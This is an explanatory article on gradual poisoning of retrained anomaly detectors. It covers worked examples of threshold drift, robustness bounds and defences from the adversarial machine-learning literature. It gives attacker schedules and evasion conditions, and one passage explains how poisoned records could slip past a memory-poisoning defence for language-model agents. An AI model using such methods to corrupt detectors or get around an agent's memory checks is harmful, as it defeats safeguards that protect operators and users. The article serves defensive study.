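# Gradual Poisoning of Retrained Detectors: How Slow Contamination Gets Past Thresholds

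## Retrained detectors and poisoning spread over several periods

Gradual poisoning is an attack on detectors that are retrained periodically. Many systems that look for spam, fraud, intrusions or faults compare new data with a model of normal data, and their operators refit that model at intervals to keep it current. An attacker who can get data into the training set adds a little in one retraining period (the interval, often a week, whose data train the detector for the next interval) and somewhat more in the one after, keeping each addition small enough to pass the detector. The attacker continues until the detector accepts as normal something it would once have flagged.

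### How an anomaly detector decides

An anomaly detector learns from normal data and flags whatever departs from it as suspect, so nobody has to describe the attack in advance. Older intrusion detectors used rules that experts wrote by hand. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) point out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that such rules often miss new kinds of intrusion.

The detector needs a model, a score and a threshold. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, describes about the simplest version possible, which grew out of a project to catch email viruses. That project's software turned each outgoing message into seven numbers, among them the count of attached files and how often the sender had lately sent mail, so that every message became a point in a seven-dimensional space. Now take the mean of the training points as the model,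 and the distance from that mean as the score. The threshold is then a radius: a point inside the sphere passes, and a point outside raises an alarm. (The actual virus detector drew a more complicated boundary. Nelson studied the sphere because it is easier to analyse.)

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) examines a detector that works the same way but uses a better model. It monitors traffic volume on the links of a backbone network, averaged over five minutes, which gives 2,016 measurements per link each week. Volumes on different links tend to rise and fall together, so principal component analysis (PCA) can account for most of the traffic with a few patterns of joint variation, four in this case. The score is the size of what remains after subtracting the part those patterns explain. A denial-of-service attack,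 which floods a victim's server with traffic to knock it out, normally leaves a large remainder.

Any such detector produces both false negatives, which are attacks it misses, and false positives, which are harmless events it flags. In one test of the email project, Nelson and colleagues used 1,200 ordinary messages and 199 that carried the BubbleBoy virus. The part of the system that had learned from normal mail alone caught all 199 infected messages but also flagged 198 ordinary ones, a false positive rate of 16.5%. When a second classifier rechecked the suspicious messages, false positives fell to 9 (0.75%), but 8 infected messages got through (4%). Tightening a threshold involves a similar tradeoff, since it catches more attacks but annoys more people with false alarms.

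The false negative rate matters most to an attacker because it is also the chance that an attack succeeds. On clean data, the network detector missed 4% of attacks.

### The retraining cycle

A model of normal data goes out of date. Customers change their habits, a company opens an office, traffic grows. This is honest drift, change that no attacker causes, and a detector that never adjusted to it would flag more and more harmless events. Periodic retraining is therefore typical in spam filtering, intrusion detection and virus detection, according to Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Nelson assumes that the operator of the network detector retrains it every week, on the traffic of the week before. One turn of the cycle, for week 5, goes like this:

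1. The system records the traffic of week 5 while a detector trained on week 4 watches it.
2. That detector scores every measurement and flags those above its threshold.
3. The operator deletes the flagged measurements from the week 5 record.
4. The operator fits a new model to what remains, and with it a new threshold.
5. The new detector goes into service for week 6, where its flags will settle which of that week's data train the detector for week 7.

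The deletion in step 3 is called self-filtering. Without it, a real attack in week 5 would enter the training set, and the next detector would learn to treat attacks as normal traffic.

But self-filtering also means that each detector selects the training data for the next one, with no independent check. Whatever scores below the threshold enters the training set as normal, including false negatives, and helps determine the next model and threshold, so a mistake in one week can make the same mistake more likely in the next. The main barrier between an attacker and the training set is therefore the detector that the attacker wants to corrupt.

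The sphere is the clearest example. Suppose the attacker wants the detector to accept a target point well outside it. The attacker submits points just inside the surface, on the side facing the target. The detector accepts them, which shifts the mean towards them and moves the sphere with it, since the radius is fixed. The attacker then submits points in the area the sphere has newly covered. After enough rounds, the sphere covers the target.

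Nelson's sphere keeps every point it accepts, so old clean data permanently counteract the attacker's points. The weekly network detector keeps only the latest week, so older data don't counteract the poisoning. However, the attacker must keep poisoning it, because one clean week of training data would replace the poisoned week.

A stricter filter can also discard clean data that change abruptly, since these look anomalous too, and this keeps the detector from catching up with the change. Nelson warned of a similar problem with a defence for spam filters that discards any training message whose inclusion makes the spam filter noticeably worse on a test set. The defence stopped a broad range of attacks, but it might also discard correctly labelled examples of a new type of spam, because these may differ greatly from earlier spam and look more like some of the legitimate mail in the training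 set.

### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning means adding data to a training set so that the trained model makes mistakes that help the attacker. In evasion, the attacker leaves the model alone and disguises the input, as when a spammer writes "V1@gra" to get past a filter. Barreno and colleagues distinguish "causative" attacks, which influence training, from "exploratory" ones, which only probe the finished model or look for inputs it gets wrong. NIST, the US standards institute, also lists poisoning and evasion as separate classes of attack.

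An attacker who disguises an attack gives something up every time, since a misspelt advertisement is harder to read and probably sells less. Poisoning takes work beforehand, but if it succeeds, the attacker can then send the real attack undisguised.

Poisoners also have different goals. Barreno and colleagues distinguish attacks on integrity, which let something harmful through, from attacks on availability, which cause so many errors that the system becomes useless. Nelson demonstrated an availability attack on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, by sending it messages full of ordinary vocabulary. Once the filter had trained on them as spam, it began to reject legitimate mail. Controlling 1% of the training messages, 101 emails, was enough to make it unusable. An attacker preparing a denial-of-service attack instead wants the detector to fail only on the route the attack will use and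 otherwise appear to work normally, because an obvious malfunction would get someone's attention.

### What the attacker can do and know

In Nelson's threat model, the attacker has taken over some machines, or a router, at one point where traffic enters the network, and plans to flood a victim beyond a particular exit. Before the flood, the attacker sends chaff, which is extra traffic meant only to poison the detector, along the same route. Chaff makes the volume on that route vary more widely. Because PCA models the largest variations as normal, the retrained model includes big swings on that route in the normal pattern, and a later flood leaves a smaller remainder.

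In Nelson's model, the attacker can only add traffic, not delay or discard other people's. The model also excludes falsifying the volume reports that the detector reads, because mismatches with neighbouring points in the network could expose the compromised router. These powers are fairly modest, since sending packets or emails takes no special access to the detector, while deleting someone else's records usually does.

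On knowledge the assumptions are more generous. Nelson follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography: the security of a system should not rest on unrealistic hopes of secrecy. The attacker therefore knows which learning algorithm the detector uses. How much the attacker knows about the traffic varies over three levels:

- An uninformed attacker knows nothing about it and adds chaff at random moments.
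- A locally informed attacker sees the current volume on the link where the chaff enters, and adds more when that link is already busy.
- A globally informed attacker knows the volume on every link, future volumes included, and can add chaff anywhere.

Nelson states that nobody could have the powers of the globally informed attacker, and uses the case to show how bad an attack could get. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which studies a different kind of classifier, assumes a similar worst case in which the attacker knows the training data. The paper describes this as generally unrealistic, though a real attacker could often collect a substitute set from the same source.

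### One period or several

In a single-period attack, the attacker puts all the poison into one retraining period. The attacker adds chaff throughout one week, the operator retrains, and the flood comes the week after. This is quick, but a dose large enough to move the model far in one step is also easy for the detector to pick up and easy to see on a graph of traffic volume.

Gradual poisoning spreads the work out. In Nelson's version the detector first trains on a clean week. In the next week the attacker adds a small total volume of chaff, $A_1$, and from then on the volume follows a growth schedule:

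$$A_t = \kappa A_{t-1}$$

The growth rate $\kappa$ is the factor by which the chaff increases each week. At $\kappa = 1.10$, seven increases nearly double the weekly amount. The attack works because a different detector scores each week's chaff. The detector that scores the chaff in the fourth poisoned week has already trained on whatever survived from the third, so it may not flag an amount that the original detector might have flagged. At the end, the attacker stops sending chaff and launches the flood against the latest poisoned detector.

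The outcome then depends on the rejection rate, the share of the poisoned data that self-filtering removes in a given period. If the chaff grows too fast, the current detector flags much of it and the next model barely changes. If it grows too slowly, the attack may take months, and the attacker has to keep control of the compromised machines throughout. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes the choice as a trade-off between the duration of the poisoning and the volume of traffic it requires. For a slow attack, Nelson has in mind someone who knows the target date well ahead, such as the date of an election or the Super Bowl. This detector retrains weekly, but the same scheme applies to any other interval.

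### Where the name comes from

Researchers worried about this attack before it had a name. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues observed that a system that trains continuously lets an adversary shape how it changes, and that gradual attacks on training "may be difficult to detect". Nelson had worked out the case of the sphere in a master's thesis the year before.

Rubinstein and colleagues used the phrase "Boiling Frog" in a 2008 two-page abstract from the University of California, Berkeley, and Intel Research. The name refers to the folk tale that a frog will sit in slowly heating water until it boils. The abstract reported that three weeks of 5% growth gave the attacker an even chance of evading the network detector. Fuller papers followed in 2009, including *Antidote*, in which Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues also built a defence.

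In 2009, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues at the University of Minnesota used almost the same name for an attack on a different kind of system. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, they credit the analogy to a colleague. They cite the 2006 taxonomy as related work but none of the Berkeley papers that use the frog, so they seem to have arrived at the analogy independently. Their target was the network coordinate system, which gives each computer a position so that the distance between two computers' positions predicts the network delay between them. Malicious machines report slightly false positions at first, then gradually increase the error.

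Each computer in this system updates its position continuously instead of retraining weekly, and ignores reports that differ too much from those it has recently accepted. This is a form of self-filtering, because the ignored reports do not enter the history it uses to check later ones. Chan-Tin and colleagues trace the weakness to two requirements that such a system can hardly drop. A computer has to accept some reports from others to find its own position, and it has to base the range of acceptable reports on recent history because network conditions vary so much. An attacker who stays within the range contributes to that history and can slowly widen the range.

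## How a threshold gives way when it is re-estimated each period: a worked example

The sphere Nelson studied has a fixed radius, so an attacker can move its centre but cannot enlarge it. Many detectors also re-estimate the radius. A common rule sets the threshold at the mean of the training scores plus $k$ standard deviations. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) suggests $k = 2.5$ for finding faults in simulated jet engines, and *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) uses $k = 5$ for finding ships that move oddly. Poison raises this kind of threshold by increasing both the mean and the standard deviation.

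### The set-up

This example uses invented numbers. Clean scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every period, so the clean data does not drift. The threshold is the mean plus 3 standard deviations, so it starts at 3. As with the weekly network detector, the operator self-filters the latest period's data and retrains on that alone.

In each period, a share $e$ of the data is poison, all with the same score $x$. The attacker knows the current threshold and sets $x$ equal to it. The detector flags only scores above the threshold, so all the poison stays in the data.

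Self-filtering also deletes a few clean scores. The example leaves out this effect, which would be small. If clean scores follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, only 0.135% of them exceed 3, and deleting those would lower the next threshold from 3 to about 2.98.

The mixture of clean data and poison has mean $ex$. The mean of its squared scores is $(1-e) + ex^2$, and subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of $(1-e) + e(1-e)x^2$. The next threshold is therefore

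$$T_{\text{next}} = ex + 3\sqrt{(1-e) + e(1-e)x^2}$$

### Four periods to reach the target

Suppose the poison makes up 10% of the data and the attacker eventually wants to launch an attack that scores 6. In the first poisoned period $x = 3$. The mean rises to 0.30 and the variance to $0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$, which gives a standard deviation of 1.31 and a new threshold of 4.22. About three quarters of that rise comes from the wider spread and only a quarter from the mean. The attacker then moves the poison up to 4.22, and so on:

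| Poisoned period | Position of the poison | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.22 |
| 2 | 4.22 | 5.17 |
| 3 | 5.17 | 5.97 |
| 4 | 5.97 | 6.68 |

The detector would still barely catch the attack after three periods, but after four it accepts it. Meanwhile, the operator sees fewer false alarms. If scores are normally distributed, the false positive rate falls from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 83,000 after the first poisoned period.

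A single-period attack with the poison at 6 fails. The detector flags every poisoned score, the operator deletes them, and the next threshold is 3 again. Without self-filtering, the same poison would have raised the threshold to 6.70. The filter helps here only by making the attacker take four periods instead of one.

### Slower and faster schedules

An attacker who does not know the threshold exactly might prefer to leave a margin. If the poison starts at 3 and moves up by 5% each period, still at 10% of the data, the threshold passes 6 after the thirteenth poisoned period, so the attack takes about three times as long. (The growth rate here applies to the poison's position, whereas in Nelson's attack it applies to the volume of chaff.) But after the first period the poison is never close to the threshold. It is at 3.15 in the second period, when the threshold is 4.22, and at 5.39 in the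 thirteenth, when the threshold is 5.94.

If the attacker moves the poison up by 20% each period, the attack fails in the fifth period. The poison passes at 3, 3.60, 4.32 and 5.18, although the last value is less than 0.1 below the threshold. By then the threshold has risen to 5.98, just short of the target, so the attacker needs a fifth period. The poison then moves to 6.22, and the detector flags all of it. Because the detector keeps only one period of data, the next threshold drops back to 3 and the attacker loses all earlier progress.

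The reason is that the percentage growth that avoids detection keeps shrinking. On the fastest schedule, the poison can increase by 41% after the first period, then by 22%, 15% and 12%. Any constant growth rate eventually exceeds this limit. Even the 5% schedule would eventually fail, once the poison passed 10.

### Where the drift stops

At a smaller share of poison the threshold does not rise indefinitely. With $e = 5\%$ and the poison always on the threshold, the sequence begins 3, 3.67, 3.97, 4.11, and each step is smaller than the last. To find where it ends, look for a threshold $T$ that reproduces itself when the poison sits on it. For a rule with $k$ standard deviations:

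$$T = eT + k\sqrt{(1-e) + e(1-e)T^2}$$

Moving $eT$ to the left, squaring both sides and dividing by $1-e$ gives

$$(1-e)T^2 = k^2 + k^2eT^2$$

and hence

$$T = \frac{k}{\sqrt{1 - e(1+k^2)}}$$

This has a solution only if $e$ is below $1/(1+k^2)$, which is 10% for $k = 3$. At a share of 5%, the drift stops at 4.24, however long the attacker continues. To reach a target at 6, the attacker needs a share above 7.5%. Just below 10%, the limit still exists but gives little protection, since at 9% it is 9.49.

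With exactly 10% poison, as in the main example, the threshold keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Its square grows by about 9 each period, so the threshold takes about a hundred periods to reach 30. Above 10%, the rise speeds up. With 20% poison, the threshold goes from 3 to 5.09, 7.69 and then 11.15, and its growth approaches 40% per period.

The dividing share comes from Cantelli's bound, an old result in probability. *Between Chebyshev and Cantelli* (Pinelis, 2010) states that at most $1/(1+k^2)$ of any distribution can lie $k$ or more standard deviations above its mean. If poison makes up more than this share of the data and all has the same value, it therefore can't lie $k$ standard deviations above the mean of that data. However high that value is, the threshold computed from the data will be higher, so the next poison can be placed higher too.

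The dividing share falls as $k$ rises, from 13.8% at $k = 2.5$ to 3.8% at $k = 5$. An operator who raises $k$ to reduce false alarms therefore also makes the threshold easier to push up without limit. The jet-engine and ship detectors take their thresholds from a fixed training set, so this would matter only if someone retrained them on data the detectors had accepted. Litmus' *Anomaly Detection*, a tool for industrial data, is closer to the example because it recomputes the mean and standard deviation over a rolling window. Even values that it flags can loosen the rule, because the accepted band, according to its documentation, widens "ever so slightly" after an anomaly in case the new values turn out to be seasonal.

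Out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike a model's training data, can have a similar dividing line even without an attacker. Some of them fill a memory bank with inputs they have classified themselves, and each wrong entry makes further wrong entries more likely. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tracked the share of wrong entries in such banks. If an extra percentage point of wrong entries raises the chance of the next error by less than one point, the share settles at a fixed level. If the increase is one point or more, wrong entries take over the bank.

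Balachandran measured a slope of about 0.95 in one common design, which is low enough for a limit to exist, yet more than 90% of the entries ended up wrong when outliers were few and came in bursts. As with 9% poison in the example, the limit can still be far too high. The paper's remedy is to judge each candidate against a frozen reserve of earlier data, which new inputs cannot influence. This kept wrong entries to 11.1% at most. However, frozen data can become outdated. A threshold set once on the original training data produced 1.94 times the intended false positive rate because normal data had changed.

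### Why outliers hide themselves

Statisticians knew about the underlying weakness long before anyone used it for an attack. In *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017) call it the masking effect, in which outliers distort the fitted model so much that it no longer detects them.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, give a small example with ten numbers. Eight of them lie between 2.1 and 2.6, and the other two are 8.2 and 8.3. Those two are plainly out of place, but they lie only 1.87 and 1.91 standard deviations above the mean. In fact no value among ten can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so a 3-standard-deviation rule can never flag anything in a sample of that size. One value in ten is a share of 10%, the same dividing share as before. (The figure is 2.85 and not 3 because the usual sample formula divides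 by $n-1$ instead of $n$.)

Masking in this form takes place within one data set. In a retrained detector, self-filtering screens out the crudest version, but not gradual poisoning.

Some recent defences lack even that screen. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a way to find poisoned records in a language-model agent's memory. Each round, the method computes the mean and standard deviation of all the records' scores and flags as suspicious any record that scores more than $\eta$ standard deviations below the mean. By Cantelli's bound, a block of poisoned records with equal scores would escape this threshold if it made up more than $1/(1+\eta^2)$ of the memory, which is a fifth for $\eta = 2$.

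### The same example with the median

The mean and the standard deviation depend on the exact value of every score, whereas the median, or middle score, depends only on how many scores lie on each side of it. The corresponding measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the scores' distances from their median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation on normally distributed data. Nelson used the median and the MAD in a hardened version of the traffic detector.

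Rousseeuw and Hubert show the difference with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. If someone records 6.31 as 63.1, the mean rises from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. The median stays at 6.28 and the scaled MAD at 0.044. The bad value is 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, which looks harmless, but 1,277.5 scaled MADs above the median.

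Now put the detector's threshold at the median plus 3 scaled MADs, with normal clean scores and 10% poison:

1. The median has half of all the data below it. The poison is all above it, so that half consists of clean scores, and it amounts to 50/90, or 55.6%, of them. The point with 55.6% of the clean scores below it is 0.14.
2. The MAD is the distance from 0.14 that takes in half of all the data, again 55.6% of the clean scores. That distance is 0.772, or 1.14 after scaling.
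3. The threshold is 0.14 plus three times the scaled MAD, which comes to 3.57.

The poison affects this calculation only as a tenth of the data on the upper side, so the threshold is the same whether the poison is at 3 or at 3,000. In the second period the attacker can move the poison up to 3.57, but the next threshold is 3.57 again, and it stays there for as long as the poison remains at 10% of the data.

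A larger share does raise it further. The table gives the level at which the threshold settles under each rule:

| Share of poison | Mean and standard deviation | Median and MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.24 | 3.26 |
| 10% | no limit | 3.57 |
| 20% | no limit | 4.47 |
| 30% | no limit | 6.08 |
| 40% | no limit | 9.61 |

To get an attack at 6 past the median rule, the attacker needs to supply about 30% of the training data, however long they wait. That is four times the 7.5% that the other rule requires.

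### Robust estimators and the breakdown point

A robust estimator is a statistic that a minority of extreme values cannot move arbitrarily far. The usual measure of robustness is the breakdown point, which Rousseeuw and Hubert define as the smallest share of the data that must be replaced to move the estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing one value is enough for the mean and the standard deviation, so their breakdown point is effectively 0 in a large sample. The median and the MAD have a breakdown point of about 50%, the highest possible, since beyond that the clean data are no longer the majority. The interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the data, has a breakdown point of 25%.

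How a retrained detector behaves depends on more than its estimator's breakdown point. The mean and standard deviation have a breakdown point of 0, yet with 5% poison the drift stopped at 4.24. The definition of breakdown point allows bad data anywhere, but self-filtering excludes points above the current threshold. With an estimator whose breakdown point is 50%, 30% poison still doubled the threshold.

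A finer measure is the maximum bias, the furthest that a given share of bad data can push an estimate. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (Adrover and Ruiz, 2025) credits Peter Huber with showing in 1964 that the median has the smallest maximum bias of any estimator of the centre that shifts by the same amount as the data when every value shifts equally. With 10% poison and clean data that are normally distributed, the median's maximum bias is the 0.14 in the example. Detectors that track many measurements at once may get less protection. Tukey's median, which extends the median to several dimensions, has a breakdown point of only a third.

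An operator can get most of the benefit by replacing only the standard deviation with a scaled MAD and keeping the mean. *TrackShield* (2026), a defence for software that follows moving objects in video, estimates each signal's normal level with a moving average and its spread with a MAD. Only frames that the detector accepts update the average, which the paper describes as limiting "contamination by obvious attacks". In the worked example, a threshold at the mean plus 3 scaled MADs would settle at 3.82 with 10% poison, not far above the 3.57 of the fully robust rule.

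Many operators still use the older rule, which sets thresholds at the mean plus or minus three standard deviations. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes a 2013 article by Leys and colleagues that found this rule still in common use for finding outliers. Robust thresholds are not new in practice, though. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) used the median and MAD because anomalies distort the mean and standard deviation.

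The robust rule's drawback is that the MAD estimates spread less precisely than the standard deviation on clean normal data. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) puts its relative efficiency at about 0.37, so it needs about 2.7 times as much data for the same precision. With 2,000 independent scores per period, the random error in three times the estimated spread would be about 0.08 instead of 0.05. This error is small compared with the 1.22 that a poisoned threshold climbs in one period, but the lower precision matters more for a detector that has only a few dozen scores to train on.

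The shape of the clean data can matter more than this loss of precision. The factor 1.4826 is correct only for normally distributed scores, and the MAD reflects only the middle of the data. If clean scores have a long upper tail, the threshold will be too low and the detector will raise more false alarms. Nelson found such tails in the network data and based the threshold on a heavier-tailed distribution instead.

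## Mathematical bounds on how far a detector can be moved

The amount of poison needed to move a fixed-radius detector depends mainly on how much old data the detector keeps and what share of the new data the attacker supplies.

### A detector that keeps all its data

Nelson's sphere has radius $R$. Nelson and Anthony Joseph published an analysis of this detector in 2006, and the detector is still a standard first example. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) use it in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* to open the part of their textbook on attacks on training.

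The assumptions strongly favour the attacker, who knows the detector's exact state and supplies all the new data once the attack begins. The detector starts with $N$ clean points and never deletes any. The target lies a distance $D$ outside the surface, so the attacker has to move the centre by $D$, and the detector retrains $T$ times during the attack.

As before, the attacker puts every point on the surface, in line with the target, since a point further in would pull the mean less. If the training set grows from $M_{t-1}$ to $M_t$ points in period $t$, the mean moves by

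$$R\,\frac{M_t-M_{t-1}}{M_t}=R\left(1-\frac{M_{t-1}}{M_t}\right)$$

This is less than $R$ however many points the attacker adds, so moving the centre by $3R$ takes at least four periods.

The attacker must also decide how to divide the points among the periods. Nelson showed that this is equivalent to stacking blocks so that they extend as far as possible over the edge of a table. Each block is $2R$ long and represents one period, with the first period at the top. Its weight is the number of attack points in that period, and the clean data add a weight $N$ at the outer tip of the top block. In the best stack, everything above a given block balances exactly on that block's outer edge. The block's own centre is $R$ further in, just as each new batch of attack points is $R$ from the current mean. Adding the block therefore shifts the stack's centre of gravity by the amount in the formula above,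 and the total overhang equals the distance the mean moves.

In the familiar version of this puzzle all the blocks weigh the same. Here the attacker chooses the weights, and it pays to put light blocks at the top and heavy ones at the bottom. To see how heavy, add up the moves: the total is $R$ times $T$ minus the sum of the ratios $M_{t-1}/M_t$. The product of those ratios is fixed at $N/(N+M)$, where $M$ is the total number of attack points, and positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal. The training set should therefore grow by the same factor in every period, which makes the best schedule geometric. Solving for $M$ gives Nelson and Joseph's bound:

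$$M \ge N\left[\left(1-\frac{D}{RT}\right)^{-T}-1\right]$$

To move the centre by $3R$ in four periods, the attacker has to quadruple the training set in each period. This means adding $3N$, $12N$, $48N$ and then $192N$ points, a total of $255N$. Adding the same total in four equal batches would move the centre by only about $2.06R$, and adding it in a single batch would move the centre by just under $R$.

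Nelson's attack on the network detector also used a geometric schedule, but its chaff grew gradually so that each week's detector would accept it. Here the detector accepts every point on its surface, and the batches have to grow because the detector becomes harder to move as data accumulate.

With more periods the attack gets cheaper. Ten periods bring the cost of a $3R$ move down from $255N$ to about $34N$, and with no limit on their number it approaches $19N$. The general limit is

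$$M \ge N\left(e^{D/R}-1\right)$$

where $e$ is the mathematical constant 2.718 and no longer the share of poison. Patience therefore saves the attacker a lot, but the cost remains exponential in the distance: $1.7N$ for one radius, $19N$ for three and $147N$ for five.

Nelson considered this a positive result, since even an attacker with complete knowledge and control needs a great deal of effort to reach distant targets. He also saw that the old data holding the centre in place against an attacker make it resist legitimate drift too, so the detector becomes less adaptable the longer it runs.

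### A detector that forgets

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied the more realistic case of a detector that keeps only $n$ points. Each time it accepts a new point, it removes an old one and updates the mean immediately, rather than at the end of a retraining period. Kloft and Laskov keep the radius fixed. They argue that operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and that re-estimating it automatically would expose it to poisoning too, as happened to the threshold in the worked example.

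They measure the attacker's progress by the relative displacement $D_i$, which is how far the centre has moved towards the target after $i$ points, in radii. For a detector that starts with $n$ points and keeps everything, they prove that

$$D_i \le \ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Solving this for $i$ gives $n(e^{D_i}-1)$, the same limit that Nelson and Joseph found.

For the detector with limited memory, the result depends on which point it removes. Kloft and Laskov compare four replacement rules:

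- Oldest-out removes the point that has been there longest.
- Random-out removes a point at random.
- Nearest-out removes the stored point closest to the new one.
- Average-out removes a point's worth of weight at the current mean, so the detector needs to store only the mean itself.

Average-out is the easiest to analyse. If the centre is at $c_i$ and the detector accepts a point $x_i$, the new centre is

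$$c_{i+1}=c_i+\frac{1}{n}(x_i-c_i)$$

The attacker again puts $x_i$ on the surface, a distance $R$ from $c_i$, so the centre moves by $R/n$. With unlimited memory the divisor would grow with every point and the steps would shrink. Here it stays at $n$, every step is the same size, and the displacement is exactly

$$D_i=\frac{i}{n}$$

The cost is now proportional to the distance. For a detector that starts with $n$ points, the two cases compare as follows:

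| Distance to move | Attack points if it keeps all data | Attack points under average-out |
|---|---|---|
| $0.18R$ | $0.20n$ | $0.18n$ |
| $1R$ | $1.7n$ | $1n$ |
| $3R$ | $19n$ | $3n$ |
| $5R$ | $147n$ | $5n$ |

Unlimited memory gives strong protection against distant targets but hardly any against near ones, because an exponential curve is almost straight at its start.

The other rules do no better on the whole. For random-out, Kloft and Laskov (2010) prove in a preprint of the same title that the expected displacement is also $i/n$, since a randomly chosen point lies, on average, at the mean. Oldest-out is somewhat worse, because once the centre is moving, the oldest points lie behind it, and removing them pushes it further forward. By the update formula, $n$ attack points move the centre by about 1.7 radii on average instead of 1, and the pace then settles at about 2 radii per $n$ points.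 Kloft and Laskov treat oldest-out as equally insecure because the attacker knows in advance which point will be removed.

Nearest-out looks more promising because a new attack point tends to replace an earlier attack point close by, so the clean data should survive for longer. The attacker can get round this by dividing the sphere into zones, each containing the places nearest to one stored point. The attacker finds the spot in each zone that would move the centre furthest, then uses the best of these spots. A clean point whose zone has dropped entirely outside the moving sphere can never be replaced and permanently holds the centre back, so the attacker has to replace clean points before their zones leave the sphere.

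Kloft and Laskov could not derive a formula for this rule, so they simulated it. They started with 100 normally distributed points in 2 to 100 dimensions, set the radius for a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, and injected 500 attack points. The centre moved at a steady rate in every case. With few dimensions, the rule resisted the attack about as well as unlimited memory over that range. The rate rose with the number of dimensions, and at 100 dimensions the centre moved faster than under average-out, because the zones are larger in high dimensions and the attacker can place each new point far from the one it replaces.

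### When honest data pull the centre back

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data, which is rare in practice. Suppose instead that a share $v$ of the incoming points is poison, and that the honest points are centred on the detector's original position. Also assume, for now, that the detector accepts every honest point.

Under average-out, a poisoned point pushes the centre forward by $R/n$. An honest point pulls it back, on average, by one $n$th of the distance it has already moved. The push is always the same but the pull gets stronger as the centre moves away, so at some distance they cancel out:

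$$vR=(1-v)D \quad\Rightarrow\quad D=\frac{v}{1-v}\,R$$

Kloft and Laskov's theorem also gives the path to this point. With $i$ now counting honest and poisoned points together, the expected displacement in radii is

$$E(D_i)=(1-a_i)\,\frac{v}{1-v},\qquad a_i=\left(1-\frac{1-v}{n}\right)^i$$

Since $a_i$ shrinks towards zero, the expected displacement approaches $v/(1-v)$ but never passes it. The random variation around it also vanishes for large $n$ and $i$. An attacker with 5% of the data can move the centre by up to 0.053 radii, one with 20% by up to 0.25 radii, and one with half the data by up to a full radius. If reaching the target requires a larger displacement, the attack fails however long it continues. The inequality for this condition is printed the wrong way round in the paper's text. A simulation with 5% poison and a memory of 100,000 points followed the predicted curve closely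 over 500,000 steps.

Kloft and Laskov call this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound for unlimited memory. The comparison is a little unfair, because the exponential bound assumes that the attacker controls every new point. If honest points keep arriving, a detector with unlimited memory has the same ceiling of $v/(1-v)$ radii but takes longer to approach it. The ceiling comes from the attacker's limited share of the data, not from forgetting old points.

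The formula also shows how much an attacker gains by working gradually. Consider a detector that retrains each week on only the latest week's data. If the poison sits on the surface, the centre has moved $v$ radii after the first week, $v+v^2$ after the second and $v+v^2+v^3$ after the third, approaching a limit of $v/(1-v)$. With 10% poison, the centre moves 0.1 radii in the first week and the limit is about 0.111, so a single-week attack achieves 90% of the possible shift. In the worked example, by contrast, the same share of poison raised the threshold without limit. For a detector with a fixed radius, gradual poisoning adds much only if the attacker supplies a large part of the data or the detector starts to reject honest points.

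### A cap on false alarms

The second of these conditions is a real danger because, as the sphere moves towards the target, honest points on the opposite side begin to fall outside it. Self-filtering then removes these points from the training data, and they are the ones that pulled the centre back most strongly. Without them, the centre moves further, more honest points drop out, and the ceiling no longer holds.

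However, each honest point that drops out is also a false alarm. Kloft and Laskov propose watching the false positive rate and stopping the updates if it exceeds a limit $\alpha$. In their model, the detector then returns to its original, safe centre. Their theorem for this case is

$$E(D_i)\le(1-a_i)\,\frac{v+\alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)},\qquad a_i=\left(1-\frac{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}{n}\right)^i$$

The fraction contains $\alpha$ twice because losing honest points has two effects. Fewer remain to pull the centre back, which gives the factor $1-\alpha$ in the denominator. Those that remain also lie, on average, slightly towards the target, which adds at most $\alpha(1-v)$ to the numerator. The proof assumes that honest data are spread symmetrically around the original centre along the direction of the attack.

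With no false positives, the bound is unchanged. With 5% poison and a 0.5% cap on false positives, the bound rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii, so a low cap preserves nearly all of the protection.

The method works only if false alarms increase during the attack. They do when the accepted region moves, but in the worked example the threshold rose and false alarms became rarer, so a cap would never have triggered. An operator also needs to be able to tell false alarms from real attacks, and needs enough data to estimate a rate well below 1%. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until the estimate is reliable. Drift in normal data also causes false alarms, so a very low cap could stop the detector from updating just when that data has changed.

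### Tests on web traffic

To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 web requests over ten days at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany and drew a sample of 2,950. They used 69 examples of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit, as the attacks. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

A real attacker can send only those points in this space that correspond to valid web requests. Kloft and Laskov approximated the ideal points by joining pieces of ordinary requests, which makes the requests longer and so more conspicuous. The joined pieces can go in a part of the request that the server ignores.

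In the first test, the attacker controlled all new data, and the detector kept 250 points under the nearest-out rule. All 20 exploits got through after the attacker injected points equal to between 2% and 35% of the number the detector held. The centre moved about half as fast as the average-out formula predicts. The paper attributes this difference to the approximations.

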